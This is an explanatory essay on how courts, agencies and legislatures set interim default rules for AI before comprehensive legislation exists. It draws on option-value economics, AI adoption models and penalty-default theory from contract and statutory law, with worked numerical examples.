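# Choosing default legal rules for AI while legislatures have not yet acted

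## What law applies before a legislature acts

A default rule applies to an activity when nobody with authority has made a specific decision about it. For example, the speed limit on an English street with lamps but no speed signs is 30 miles per hour, because Parliament set that general limit for lit streets and the local council has not chosen another one for that street.

When no statute specifically addresses a new use of AI, an older law written for another purpose usually governs it until someone replaces that law. For example, no legislature had specifically addressed face-search engines when Clearview AI, an American company, built one by copying billions of images from platforms such as Facebook. People sued the company under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act and the privacy laws of several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement, according to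 *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Some default rules are accidents of this kind, while others are interim rules, which their makers intend to last only until a legislature decides. Choosing a good interim rule is hard because the judges, agency heads and governors who choose it usually lack the legislature's authority to settle the matter. They also have to work with existing law.

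### Who fills the gap

Courts often act before legislatures because a judge must decide a case even when no statute addresses it. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation to Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Existing contract law can also apply to AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts without a person reviewing each step, so a shopping agent built on a language model can probably bind its user. In copyright, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author. A picture made entirely by a machine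 therefore gets no protection, though Congress never voted on the question.

Rules made through lawsuits come late and piecemeal. A court acts only when someone sues, typically after the harm, and its ruling binds only the courts below it. A settlement like Clearview's creates no precedent, so other companies learn roughly what such a claim may cost but not whether the conduct was illegal. Courts can also block a statute, and the older law then applies again. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could chill parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects.

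Government agencies can act sooner by using powers that predate the technology. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has had authority over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In December 2023 it used that authority against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The resulting order barred Rite Aid from using such surveillance for five years. State agencies do the same with state law. California, for example, has issued regulations that apply its employment-discrimination rules to automated hiring systems.

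An agency may also act without making a binding rule. It can publish guidance, which explains how it reads the law, or exercise enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce a rule that applies. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not intend to enforce its medical-device requirements against many low-risk health apps that meet the legal definition of a device. Agencies can easily withdraw guidance or enforcement discretion, and doing so can mislead people about what the law requires. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still covered AI hiring tools after the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on them in January 2025, but some employers may have concluded that the tools were now unregulated.

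Presidents and governors fill gaps with executive orders, which direct the government's own agencies. President Trump's order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", but an order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News found no indication that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money from one (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

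The states have meanwhile produced most of the new law. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 enacted. More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign media, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Broad bills have been less successful. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills on the most advanced models through June 2026. It found that the most demanding bills had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. A developer that sells nationwide has to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere or build different versions, so one state's statute can act as the default for the whole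 country.

Private parties also write rules. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and the agreement that ended the strike bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use the tools. It binds only its signatories, and illustrators, who have similar worries, have no comparable agreement. Technical standards reach further once a legislature refers to them. Following the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, is voluntary under federal law, but Texas protects a company from liability if its risk programme "substantially complies" with the framework, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

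These sources of law can conflict, and US law ranks them. The Constitution comes first, then federal statutes and the regulations validly made under them, then state law. Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Contracts can set terms only where these laws leave room. Guidance and executive orders are outside this ranking because they instruct officials and do not directly bind companies. Someone who wants to know what law applies to a new AI use would do well to check general statutes first, such as those on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and product liability, and then look for laws specific to AI.

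### What the Loper Bright ruling changed for agencies

Until legislatures act on AI, much of the work of filling the gap depends on how far agencies can extend old statutes. The US Supreme Court limited that power in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a fisheries agency that required herring boats to pay for the observers they carried. The statute was unclear on whether the agency could do this.

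Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, a court reviewing an agency's reading of a statute first asked whether the statute was clear on the point. If it was not, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another one was better. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

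Agencies keep some latitude after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that overturned *Chevron*. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or set "appropriate" standards, and a court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. Courts still defer to agencies on findings of fact, and older decisions that upheld agency rules under *Chevron* remain good law. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so state courts follow their own state's approach when they review state rules such as California's hiring regulations.

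In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission declared that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on telephone calls, which made most robocalls with cloned voices illegal without the recipient's consent. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about faxed advertisements under the same law, that trial judges need not follow the Commission's interpretation. The wording of the law seems to strongly support the Commission's reading on AI voices, and every court may well accept it. But a company that relies on an agency's reading, or fears it, now has to guess how a judge would interpret the law.

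After *Loper Bright*, federal agencies can keep an AI use allowed more easily than they can forbid it, unless Congress has given them clear power. An agency that wants to forbid a use under an old statute has to defend its reading of the statute in court, but it can often leave a use alone by declining to enforce, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that courts may not review such decisions. Declining to enforce doesn't always shield a use from legal challenge, because many statutes, such as Illinois's biometric law, let private people sue.

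New legislation can grant that power. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI models, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with express authority to write rules on listed subjects. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, explains that the bill would allow 180 days for each of three rulemakings. A court reviewing those rules would start from an explicit grant of authority.

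### Four tools for an interim rule

Whoever sets an interim rule has four main tools. One is a restrictive default, which forbids an activity unless someone obtains permission or a law allows it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it.

A permissive default allows an activity unless someone forbids it, though general law still applies. Most software reaches the market this way, and its developer can be held liable afterwards for fraud, negligence or discrimination.

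A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless the legislature or agency renews it. The legislature or agency must therefore make a second decision by that date, and it may choose to do nothing.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which selected firms get guidance or temporary relief from rules. Utah and Texas run AI sandboxes. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one in a 2025 draft bill, which Roll Call described in *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

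Restrictive and permissive defaults set the direction of a rule, while sunset clauses and sandboxes limit how long it lasts or whom it covers, so they can be combined. A city could forbid police use of facial recognition for two years (a restrictive default with a sunset clause) and let one department test it under supervision in the meantime (a sandbox). A permissive default can also have an end date, so that a product stays legal for three years and then needs approval. Sandboxes fit permissive defaults less well because firms gain little from relief where few rules apply, and the trial mainly helps the regulator learn.

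Real proposals mix these tools. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would have set requirements for developers of the most advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these requirements with those in state laws. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For any matter that only the states had regulated, this amounts to a permissive default with a sunset clause, even though the bill as a whole adds federal duties.

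### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, once someone notifies them. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. The version enacted in December 2025 has a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies. Defence bills pass every year, so they carry AI provisions that would stall as separate bills, but they are poorly suited to rules on hiring tools or chatbots.

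Other measures have got part of the way through Congress. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned to the FRONTIER Act, which House leaders referred to committee on the 23rd. It was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Proposals to freeze state AI laws outright have fared worse. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop one, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

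In September 2026, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune were negotiating a bill in the most ambitious Senate effort so far. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, the company could challenge that decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text. Sources on Capitol Hill told Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the bill was the only viable option before 2027. By the end of the month, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only action Congress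 could plausibly take before the November elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

Democrats won both chambers in those elections and will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Thune and Cruz will also lose the posts from which they ran the Senate talks.

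House Democrats' plans as of November include investigations backed by subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, whom they have chosen as the next Speaker, promised one into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Investigations can build a case for a bill, but existing rules stay in place during the hearings.

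AI has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates that the Senate was acting too slowly. His letter proposes a select committee on AI and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own capabilities without human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint House and Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

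Congress can create committees without the president, but he can veto any bill it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, and Hickenlooper put the Democrats' possible strength at 56 Senate seats. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration's preference for light regulation to constrain what can pass, and welcomes it. A comprehensive statute therefore looks unlikely early in 2027, and the interim rules may have to last a long time.

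The European Union, by contrast, already has a statute that sorts AI uses by risk. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and bans on listed practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025, although the EU has postponed some later duties. Default rules still matter there because most uses fall outside the Act's stricter categories. Much as in the United States, those uses are legal, and general law on data protection, product safety and discrimination applies to them.

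## Weighing a wrong ban against a wrong permission

An interim rule for a new use of AI can be wrong in two ways. A restrictive default may keep a safe and useful product away from people, and a permissive default may let a harmful one spread. Nobody knows at the start which is happening, but evidence often comes in later, and the rule can then change. The better default therefore depends partly on how likely the use is to be harmful, and partly on how people will find out whether it is and whether they can still act by then.

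### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can still control a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the remedies he proposed.

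Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but change was hard because so much else had come to depend on the car.

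Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they could find a mistake quickly and easily and undo it with little loss. He called this property corrigibility. A regulator setting an interim rule can use the same test. Even if the regulator cannot tell whether an AI use is harmful, they may be able to tell whether a wrong ban or a wrong permission would be easier to notice and reverse.

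Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without forecasting how common and serious mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He also thinks that our knowledge of most technologies' effects falls somewhere between total ignorance and certainty. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of petrol cars. Many AI uses are probably closer to the electric car. A hiring tool is new, for example, but employers and courts have decades of experience with discrimination in hiring.

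### Option value

Economists had already found a way to put a value on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, separately studied irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, goes through the derivation. In it, a planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain, but the planner will learn them before the second decision.

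Suppose a road through a forest is worth 1 in the first period. In the second period it is worth 10 with probability 0.7, or it loses 20 with probability 0.3 because the forest turns out to be valuable. The second-period average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A planner who works only with averages will build now, because building now is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and building later is worth 1. But a planner who waits will know the road's second-period value by then and will build only if it is 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

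The option value is 7, the value of waiting and using the facts, minus 1, the value of waiting but still deciding by the average. The result, 6, equals the loss of 20 that the planner avoids times its probability of 0.3. If B is the road's net benefit in the second period and E means the average over possible outcomes, the option value is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0). It can never be negative, because a planner who has the facts can always do what an uninformed planner would have done.

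This result holds even for people who are indifferent to risk. Henry proved that they make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages. The proof covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to scale. When a planner can vary the scale and benefits are not proportional to it, uncertainty does not always favour waiting.

Losing option value is a cost to weigh against an irreversible project's benefits, and it does not by itself rule the project out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise this when defending the original argument in *Quasi-Option Value*. In the example above, the planner should still build immediately if the road is worth more than 6 in the first period.

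The option value argument requires uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse and a chance of learning more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Opponents of early regulation use this point. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, argued in comments to the White House science office that regulators who act early impose costs nobody can recover and lose the chance to write a rule based on observed results. ICLE treats option value as a reason to hold back regulation, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry used it as a reason to hold back development. The concept itself favours whichever choice, a ban or permission, leaves more room to change course.

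### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the most cited attempt to apply this reasoning to AI, supports going slowly. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time. Each sector then using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities and may be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

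A sector should switch to the new technology when its yearly gain exceeds its yearly expected loss. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times the lifetime loss from being stuck. As the technology improves and years pass without a disaster, the gain eventually exceeds the expected loss in every sector. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt first, and adoption should typically start slowly and then speed up.

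Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and half of sectors unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch until about year 18, when the estimated chance of disaster has fallen from 20% to about 9%.

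If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sector should switch sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth can be a reason to delay full adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future count for more relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. This holds only when the damage is larger than what the sector produces with the new technology. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt earlier, though still gradually.

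The long delays depend partly on two assumptions. The first is that some sectors cannot switch back. If all of them could, the expected loss would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. The second is that the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting loses nothing at first. That doesn't seem true of AI uses that already save people a lot of work. The estimates also depend on figures, such as the 20% chance of disaster, that Acemoglu and Lensman call hugely uncertain.

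The most important assumption for an interim rule is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. They also say early use might teach people more, but leave that possibility to later work.

In their model, regulation is also justified because companies bear only part of the harm they cause. Disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Companies therefore adopt the technology too early, and sometimes the most harmful sectors adopt it first. The ideal remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its companies do not bear. A simpler remedy lets sectors with little potential for harm choose freely and bars the others until a set date. Acemoglu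 and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it is a permissive default for some uses and a moratorium on the rest, with no supervised trial. They prove that some policy of this type is better than leaving companies alone, provided that regulators know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

### When people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied to them by changing the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they can reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt either fully at once or not at all. Full adoption can be right even when the first period is likely to bring a net loss, because people learn from it whether to continue. If they cannot reverse adoption, there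 is again a case for caution, and even an optimistic planner may want to start with partial use.

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985, calling learning "dependent" if it requires development and "independent" if it does not. An oil company learns whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells, but biologists can learn whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common for environmental harm. When learning does require development, they added, the right policy depends on how much development is needed, because a large one is unnecessary if a small one would reveal almost everything.

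The case for waiting may disappear when people can learn only by making an irreversible commitment. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. An auditor can check whether a hiring tool ranks women lower by running it on old applications, without any employer relying on it. But researchers can only find out how years of AI tutoring affect teenagers by studying teenagers who have used AI tutors for years. Acemoglu and Lensman give AI in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be impossible to roll back. It may be among the harder cases because people learn about its effects slowly, only from use, and may not be able to act on what they learn.

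### A worked example

A small example shows how learning and reversibility affect the choice. Suppose a new AI use is safe with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3. In each period, full use is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful. A regulator picks a rule for the first period and may change it for the second, and both periods count equally. The payoffs are illustrative and correspond to a benefit of 10 and damage of 40 in Gans's model.

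Two more probabilities describe how well the regulator can correct a mistake. Let r be the chance that the regulator stops a use after learning that it is harmful, and let s be the chance that it lifts a ban after learning that the ban is needless. Customers who depend on a product can make r low, and companies that profit from a ban can make s low.

Suppose the regulator permits the use first. The first period is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, and by its end everyone knows whether the use is harmful. A safe use continues, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. A harmful use continues only if the regulator fails to stop it, which has probability 1 − r and adds −9 × (1 − r) on average. The total is −2 + 7 − 9 × (1 − r) = −4 + 9r.

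A ban is worth 0 in the first period. If researchers or other countries establish the facts in the meantime, the regulator keeps the ban on a harmful use and lifts it from a safe one with probability s, so the second period is worth 0.7 × s × 10 = 7s. But if the facts can be learned only by allowing the use, the regulator knows no more in the second period than in the first. Permission would still be worth −2 for that period, so the regulator keeps the ban, and the total is 0.

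Permission therefore beats a ban that yields no information when −4 + 9r > 0, that is, when r exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. This holds even though the use loses 2 on average in the first period, because permission lets the regulator find out whether the use is worth having.

A ban looks much better if others are learning the facts. It then yields more than 5 whenever s exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Permission yields 5 when the regulator can always stop a harmful use (r = 1).

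The regulator could also allow a trial. Suppose it runs at 5% of full scale and reveals the truth with probability 0.8. The first period is worth 5% of −2, which is −0.1. The probability that the trial shows the use is safe is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If s is 0.9, the regulator then opens the market with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.56 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.04. If the trial reveals harm or nothing, the regulator ends it and the second period is worth 0. The total is 5.04 − 0.1 = 4.94. Even a regulator who could never shut down a harmful trial would lose at most another 0.45, because the trial is small.

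| Rule in the first period | Circumstances | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | r = 1 | 5 |
| Permission | r = 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Permission | r = 0 | −4 |
| Ban | Others learn the facts, s = 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Ban | Only use teaches | 0 |
| Trial at 5% scale | Reveals the truth with probability 0.8, s = 0.9 | 4.94 |

The trial is almost as good as permission with perfect reversal and clearly better than permission with r = 0.8. But that ranking depends on a small trial being very informative. If the trial revealed the truth only half the time, it would be worth 3.05, slightly less than permission with r = 0.8. Under Gans's assumptions, a trial at 5% scale would have only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful use. If it showed no sign of harm, the estimated chance of harm would fall only from 30% to about 29%, which is too little to justify opening the market, and the regulator would have given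 up 0.1 to run the trial.

Regulators can also let a technology scale up in steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. Its model includes learning both from use and from the passage of time. It assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to harm or too much to gains, and that nobody can scale the technology back down.

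The cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company is privately learning. A company biased towards speed will go slower than the cap only when it has good reason to be careful, and society benefits from that care. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper on learning from use, policies without a firm limit have unbounded worst-case losses.

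Taxes are also inadequate in the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), because developers disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what each developer believes. Under the model's best policy, the regulator first chooses between releasing an algorithm immediately and testing it in a sandbox. After a test, the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw it.

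### What the example leaves out

The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the gain of 10 may go to a company and its customers while the loss of 30 falls on people who never chose to use the product. A regulator might reasonably give those losses extra weight, especially if the victims cannot get compensation. Bans also harm people, such as patients whom a diagnostic tool would have helped, but these people are harder to identify because the product never reached them.

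The example also has only one regulator. A state that bans a use can get the value 7s only if someone else finds out the facts, often another state that permits the use. If every state waits for another to go first, and the facts can be learned only through use, each gets 0. A state that bans an online product may also lose the gains from it and still suffer harm from people using it elsewhere.

When one state's rule acts as the default for the whole country, nobody can compare its results with those of a state that chose differently. ICLE gives the example of a California law on publishing documentation about training data, which affects everyone because developers cannot feasibly train a separate model for each state.

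The probabilities are a bigger problem, because nobody knows them for a new technology. If the chance that the use is safe is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the value of permission with r = 0.8 falls from 3.2 to −2.4, while the value of the trial falls only from 4.94 to 4.02. If the chance is 0.9, permission is worth 14.4 and the trial only 6.78. A trial therefore protects a regulator with poor estimates from a bad outcome, but it gives up much of the value of permission if the use is very probably safe.

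The possibility of catastrophic loss makes this uncertainty worse. If full-scale use in the first period of the example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the value of permission falls by 10, to at most −5, and even a ban from which regulators learn nothing is better. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the value of permission falls by only 1 and can still be 4. A regulator could not learn from experience with a new technology which of these two probabilities is right before the decision is due.

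Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a loss matters in proportion to its size, and they acknowledge that risk aversion could change their results substantially. They also find that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the average damage is small.

### Precautionary and cost-benefit replies

Writers who favour precaution can reply that these omissions mostly strengthen their case. If nobody knows the probabilities, and one mistake could be enormous and permanent, avoiding that mistake matters more than getting the best average outcome. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. They do not try to show that such AI will arrive, so their argument will not persuade someone who doubts it.

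Cost-benefit writers can reply that a large enough imagined loss would justify banning almost anything. A ban might also cause a catastrophe, for example by delaying a tool that would have stopped a cyberattack or a pandemic. "Irreversible" is also vague, because time can't be reversed and so every loss is in a sense permanent, including the treatment a patient never received. Croy similarly argues against Collingridge that knowing mistakes will happen doesn't show that they will be serious enough to be worth guarding against.

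Much of the disagreement is about r and s. ICLE's argument for holding back regulation is strongest if s is low, because a premature rule would then stay in force even after evidence showed it was wrong. The precautionary argument is strongest if r is low, because a harmful product would then stay in use after the harm was known. Either side can be right about a particular AI use. If both r and s are low, the first decision will probably last, and waiting for better evidence will help only if the evidence comes before the decision.

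## Choosing a rule that gets the legislature to act

Whether a wrong interim rule gets corrected depends partly on whom it hurts, because those people have to ask the legislature to change it. If judges decide that AI companies may train models on copyrighted books without paying, authors who want payment must persuade Congress to pass a law. If judges decide the opposite, the companies must persuade Congress. Some groups are much better at this than others. A judge who cannot tell which rule is right could therefore consider ruling against the side that would be more likely to get the legislature to decide the question.

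### Penalty defaults in contracts

The idea comes from contract law. Every contract leaves gaps, which courts fill with default rules that the parties can replace with their own terms. Lawyers traditionally favoured the rule that most parties would have chosen, since it saves those parties from having to write it down. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a rule that at least one party would not want, which they called a penalty default. A party that dislikes the rule has to raise the matter and bargain for other terms, which reveals information to the other party or to the courts.

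Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a mill owner who would lose an unusual amount from a delay must tell the carrier beforehand to recover that loss, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care. If carriers had to pay for every loss, the mill owner could keep quiet and pay the same price as customers with little at stake.

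Another example comes from American sales law. If a contract omits the price, a court will supply a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, the court generally will not enforce it. This in effect sets the quantity at zero, which hardly anyone signing a contract wants. The rule therefore gets the parties to write the quantity down, which takes them far less effort than it would take a court to work it out later.

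Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no real penalty defaults and that the usual examples have other explanations. He may be right about existing law, but someone choosing a new rule can still use the reasoning behind penalty defaults.

### Elhauge's theory of unclear statutes

In *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (2002), Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge applied similar reasoning to statutes that remain unclear after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. He argued that the judge should then estimate what legislators could enact and choose the reading that would leave them least dissatisfied. The best evidence is what current officials have done, such as passing a related statute or adopting an agency policy. Without such evidence, the judge estimates what the legislature that passed the statute would have wanted.

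This method often favours a moderate reading, even when an extreme one is more likely to be exactly what legislators want. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they want a strict rule, a 25% chance that they want a moderate one and a 35% chance that they want a lax one. Count a reading that is one step off as an error of 1, and a reading that is two steps off as an error of 2. The expected error is 0.25 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.95 for the strict reading, 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 for the moderate one and 0.25 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.05 for the lax one.

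In the companion article, *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge argued that when the estimate of what legislators want is too uncertain to be much use, the judge may rule against the side that is better able to get the legislature to respond. He used this to explain why judges follow some traditional rules of interpretation that seem to go against what legislators want. For example, judges read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, although most legislators would probably prefer a tougher reading. Prosecutors can often get the legislature to pass a clearer statute, while people accused of crimes seldom can.

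In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the federal mail fraud statute did not cover schemes to deprive citizens of honest government. The next year, Congress passed a provision covering such schemes. If the Court had chosen the broad reading and Congress had disliked it, the defendants would have had little chance of getting it changed.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that Congress wants reading A and a 40% chance that it wants reading B. If the judge wrongly chooses A, the people harmed are poorly organised and have a 10% chance of getting Congress to correct the mistake. If the judge wrongly chooses B, the people harmed are well organised and have an 80% chance. Choosing A leaves a lasting mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and choosing B with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so B is the better choice even though Congress probably wants A. But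 if the judge is 90% sure that Congress wants A, the probabilities become 0.09 for A and 0.18 for B, and the judge should choose A.

Corrections also take time. If the ruling matters for ten years and a correction takes d years, the expected number of years under the wrong rule is 0.4 × (0.1d + 0.9 × 10) = 3.6 + 0.04d for A and 0.6 × (0.8d + 0.2 × 10) = 1.2 + 0.48d for B. B is better only if Congress would act within about five and a half years. Elhauge therefore recommends provoking the legislature only when the benefit of a clear decision outweighs the harm of an unwelcome rule in the meantime. *Statutory Default Rules* (2008) develops his full theory.

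### Objections to the theory

Judges may misjudge which rule will get the legislature to act, because they would have to estimate what hundreds of legislators want and how well each side can lobby, which an election can change. Legislators also leave some gaps deliberately because they could not agree, and a court that fills such a gap with a harsh rule upsets a compromise. There may also be no useful information to draw out yet. A paper on the Supreme Court's presumptions about statutes, *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults*, contrasts rules that draw out information someone already has with rules that let a chosen third party fill the gap when new facts emerge. For an AI use that nobody understands yet, authorising an agency to decide later may work better than provoking Congress to decide now.

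Legislatures often do not respond to court rulings. Richard Hasen's *End of the Dialogue?* (2013) found that Congress overrode the Supreme Court's readings of statutes an average of about 12 times in each two-year term between 1975 and 1990, but fewer than three times per term between 2001 and 2012. A judge who rules against a powerful group today therefore has less reason to expect Congress to respond than a judge who did so in 1980.

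The losing party may also be weak. People wrongly rejected by a hiring program usually don't know it, so they are unlikely to organise. Elhauge's theory accounts for this by having courts rule against the stronger side, but that side may then write the new law unopposed.

The theory is also hard for a US federal judge to follow openly. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to adopt a statute's best reading, which leaves little room for ruling against a company because it has good lobbyists. Governors and agency heads have more freedom, within their legal powers, to choose an interim rule based on how they expect the legislature to respond.

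### Piano rolls

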